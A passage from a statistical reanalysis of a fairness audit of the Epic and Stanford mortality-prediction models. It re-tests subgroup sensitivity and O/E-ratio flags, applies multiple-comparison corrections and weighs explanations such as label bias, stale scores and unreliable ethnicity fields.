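| Primary care, aged 60 to 70 | 1/10 | 24/58 | −0.13 to 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Primary care, aged 70 to 80 | 1/15 | 24/53 | −0.09 to 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.006 |
| Oncology, Hispanic or Latino, race "Other" | 2/22 | 26/83 | −0.05 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.28 | 0.055 |
| Oncology, men in that group | 0/13 | 28/92 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Hospital medicine, aged 50 to 60 | 0/11 | 26/122 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.12 |

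The flag in the first row depends on the choice of bootstrap interval. The published interval lies entirely below the whole sample's, which starts at 0.26. The percentile interval from the same resamples would run from about 0 to 0.33 and overlap the whole sample's interval, as the Wilson interval does.

The flag for ages 70 to 80 has better support. Whether it remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons depends on which comparisons the analyst groups together, a choice that a protocol would have settled in advance. Holm's method raises the *p*-value to 0.04 if the analyst counts only the seven age bands with positive labels in primary care, and to 0.13 with all 22 primary care comparisons.

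The two primary care rows are also part of a larger pattern. The model gave a positive prediction to 3 of the 32 patients with a positive label who were 80 or younger, and to 22 of the 36 who were older (*p* about 0.00001). The cut at 80 was chosen after seeing the results, but the difference would remain significant after correction for all 143 comparisons. The model does find a smaller share of the younger patients whom doctors worry about. A fixed threshold would produce some of this gap anyway, since age is one of the model's predictors and younger patients are less likely to reach a 15% risk. The doctors' judgments also covered two years, and the model's predictions only one.

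In oncology, the published interval for the Hispanic or Latino group ends at 0.18 and the interval for the whole sample starts at 0.18, so the flag depends on the third decimal place. The flag also depends on how the analyst defines the group. One more Hispanic patient, recorded as White, had a positive label that the model missed. Including that patient changes the result from 2/22 to 2/23 and the *p*-value from 0.055 to 0.03.

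The result for the men, 0/13, is more striking, but its *p*-value of 0.02 would not be significant after correction for the 29 sensitivity comparisons for this model in oncology. According to the paper's abstract, both models had lower sensitivity in these men. For the Stanford model, this claim is based on two patients in hospital medicine, both of whom it missed, but in oncology it found 10 of 12.

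### A gap with no flag

The audit's rule also missed a gap in hospital medicine, where the Epic model found 6 of 64 White patients with a positive label and 20 of 69 others. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 32 and a *p*-value of 0.005, which is stronger evidence than for any of the five flagged rows. The audit did not flag this row because its overlap rule is far too strict for a subgroup with nearly half of the positive labels. After Holm's correction for the 32 sensitivity comparisons in that dataset, the *p*-value is about 0.15, so the evidence for this gap is not conclusive either.

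The same weakness affects the abstract's statement that performance did not differ by sex. Each sex makes up about half of the sample, so the rule had almost no chance of flagging a difference. In hospital medicine, the Epic model's sensitivity was 9/67 in men and 17/66 in women, a difference of −12 points (interval −26 to 1, *p* = 0.07). These data are not enough to show that the model works equally well for both sexes.

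### A flag that prevalence largely explains

In hospital medicine, 2 of the Stanford model's 7 positive predictions for Hispanic or Latino patients of "Other" race were correct, compared with 68 of 85 in the whole sample. Lu and colleagues report this as a significantly lower positive predictive value, although seven is below their own minimum of ten. The difference is also significant by Fisher's test against the rest of the sample (*p* = 0.003).

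But only 16% of these patients had a positive label, compared with 44% of the whole sample. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in this group as it did overall, its positive predictive value here would be about 49%. Three or four correct out of seven positive predictions would then be typical, and two would not be unusual. The test correctly detects a difference, but there is little sign that the model works worse in this group.

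### The O/E ratio in oncology

The Epic model's O/E ratio in oncology is 6.9 (5.6 to 8.6) for Hispanic or Latino patients of "Other" race and 3.0 (2.7 to 3.4) for the whole sample. The printed totals are enough to compare this subgroup directly with the rest of the sample.

| | Hispanic or Latino, race "Other" | All other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 30 | 120 |
| Positive labels | 22 (73%) | 83 (69%) |
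| Total predicted by the model | 3.2 (11%) | 31.6 (26%) |
| O/E ratio | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Standard error of ln(O/E) | 0.110 | 0.061 |

The first ratio is 2.6 times the second, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.3. The difference is more than seven standard errors, so it would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. Doctors gave positive labels about equally often in the two groups, so the gap comes almost entirely from the model's lower scores.

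This result is more precise than the sensitivity for the same patients because it uses all 30 records and their exact scores, while sensitivity uses only 22 records and whether each score reached 45%. The difference also explains why the audit's required sample size was only 19 oncology patients. When 70% of labels are positive, 19 patients are enough to estimate an O/E ratio of 1 with an interval from 0.74 to 1.34, but only about 13 of them can be used to estimate sensitivity.

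A group of 30 is also too small for a calibration plot. Riley and colleagues simulated evaluations of a perfectly calibrated model with 100 patients each. Across these evaluations, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. The audit's plots divide patients into fifths, so each point for a group of 30 is based on six records.

The calculation assumes that the predicted total is fixed, which favours a small *p*-value. If the standard deviation of the scores is 15 percentage points in this group and 25 in everyone else, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.13 to about 0.30, the interval for the ratio widens to 1.5 to 4.7, and *p* is about 0.001. That is still good evidence of a difference, but much weaker than a difference of seven standard errors would be. The researchers had the individual scores and could have avoided the assumption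 by resampling whole patients and recalculating both totals.

### What could explain it

Two oncologists who co-wrote the audit supplied all the oncology labels. If they overestimated the risk of Hispanic patients, the O/E ratio would be too high even if the model had no fault. The surprise question is not a strong substitute for the outcome. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* pooled 56 studies and found a sensitivity of 69% and a positive predictive value of 40%, so most patients with a positive answer survived the period in question. *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care* found that 55% of clinicians' responses were internally inconsistent.

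The Stanford model is a useful check because it was evaluated against the same two doctors' labels. If biased labels were the whole explanation, its O/E ratio should also be raised in the Hispanic or Latino group, but it was 1.8 there and 1.7 overall. The model also identified 16 of the group's 19 patients with a positive label. Lu and colleagues, too, lean toward the view that the Epic model underestimates risk in this group. The check is imperfect because the doctors could see the Stanford model's predictions, and one of them sometimes consulted these for patients with rarer cancers, which would bring the labels closer to the predictions.

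The researchers could extract the Epic scores for oncology only once, on 14 June 2021. The doctors labelled patients between 15 August 2021 and 19 March 2022, when those scores were two to nine months old. The Stanford scores were up to date. A patient who was diagnosed or became much sicker after June would have a low Epic score and a positive label. If this was more common among Hispanic patients, for example because more of them were new to Stanford, it would produce this pattern. Comparing how long each group had been under Stanford's care would be a quick test, but scoring every patient on the day of the label would be a better one.

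The researchers could not link 52 of the 202 usable oncology labels to an Epic score and demographic data, so they excluded them. The gap could be partly an artefact if the missing patients differed between groups.

Each record is a hospital stay, so some patients appear more than once. These repeat admissions matter most for the sensitivities. If the 13 records of Hispanic men came from ten patients, and the model missed all of them, the *p*-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.06. Repeats are less likely to explain the O/E ratio. Even with the wider standard error, the difference would stay significant unless patients appeared nearly three times on average, with the same result each time.

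"Hispanic or Latino, race Other" combines two unreliable fields in the health record. In *Reliability and Fairness Audits of Clinical AI Models using STARR-OMOP*, a presentation of the audit, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) cite a check at a Stanford family medicine clinic that compared records with patients' own descriptions. The records were wrong for all 23 Hispanic patients and for 37% of the 147 patients overall. The slide reporting this check is headed "Caveat: all results are probably wrong". Random misclassification usually makes groups look more alike, so it is unlikely to have caused a gap this large. But it makes it unclear who these 30 patients are and whether the result applies to Hispanic patients in general.

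A later study, *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025), compared the Epic model's predictions with actual deaths among 1,283 outpatients with metastatic cancer. The model's AUROC was 0.71 (0.62 to 0.80) in Hispanic patients and 0.74 (0.71 to 0.77) in non-Hispanic patients. The difference of −0.03 has an interval from about −0.12 to 0.06, so the study neither confirms a gap in ranking nor rules out a large one.

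The AUROC does not measure calibration, so it does not test the audit's finding either. An O/E ratio or sensitivity by ethnicity, calculated from the same deaths, would test it. Gensheimer and colleagues also report that Epic does not intend the score as a calibrated risk. That makes the overall O/E ratio of 3.0 less of a failing, but staff who use one threshold for everyone would still miss patients whose scores are too low for their condition.

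### Which flags stand

The O/E flag for Hispanic or Latino patients of "Other" race in oncology still reflects a statistical difference, but the cause is unknown. The hospital has good reason to rescore these patients and check the results against deaths before using the Epic model to choose whom to approach about advance care planning. Until then, doctors can review this group's need for planning without relying on the score.

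Rechecking does not support the sensitivity flags for ages 60 to 70 in primary care and 50 to 60 in hospital medicine, or the 17 that are based on one patient. The flags for ages 70 to 80 and for Hispanic men in oncology are worth following up but remain undetermined after correction. The subgroups whose flags were not supported are also undetermined, because none of these groups is large enough to rule out an important gap.

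Three of the audit's rows would then look like this:

| Measure and setting | Subgroup | Records | Event count | Estimate (95% interval) | Compared with complement (95% interval) | Adjusted *p* | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, primary care | Aged 60 to 70 | 51 | 10 | 10% (2 to 40) | −31 points (−47 to 1) | 1.00 | Undetermined |
| Sensitivity, oncology | Hispanic or Latino, race "Other" | 30 | 22 | 9% (3 to 28) | −22 points (−35 to −1) | 1.00 | Undetermined |
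| O/E ratio, oncology | Hispanic or Latino, race "Other" | 30 | 22 | 6.9 (5.6 to 8.6) | 2.6 times as high (2.0 to 3.3) | <0.001 | Gap shown |

These notes belong under the table:

- All three rows are for the Epic model. Event count means patients whose doctor would not be surprised by their death within two years (primary care) or one year (oncology).
- The *p*-values come from Fisher's exact test for sensitivity and a *z* test of the logarithms for the O/E ratio, with Holm's correction for 143 comparisons per measure. The intervals are not adjusted.
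- In the second row, the interval narrowly excludes zero although the uncorrected *p*-value is 0.055, because Fisher's test is more cautious than Newcombe's interval.
- The calculations treat repeat admissions as independent, and the O/E interval treats the predicted total as fixed. Both make the intervals too narrow.
- Ethnicity and race come from the health record, and the oncology scores are two to nine months older than the labels.
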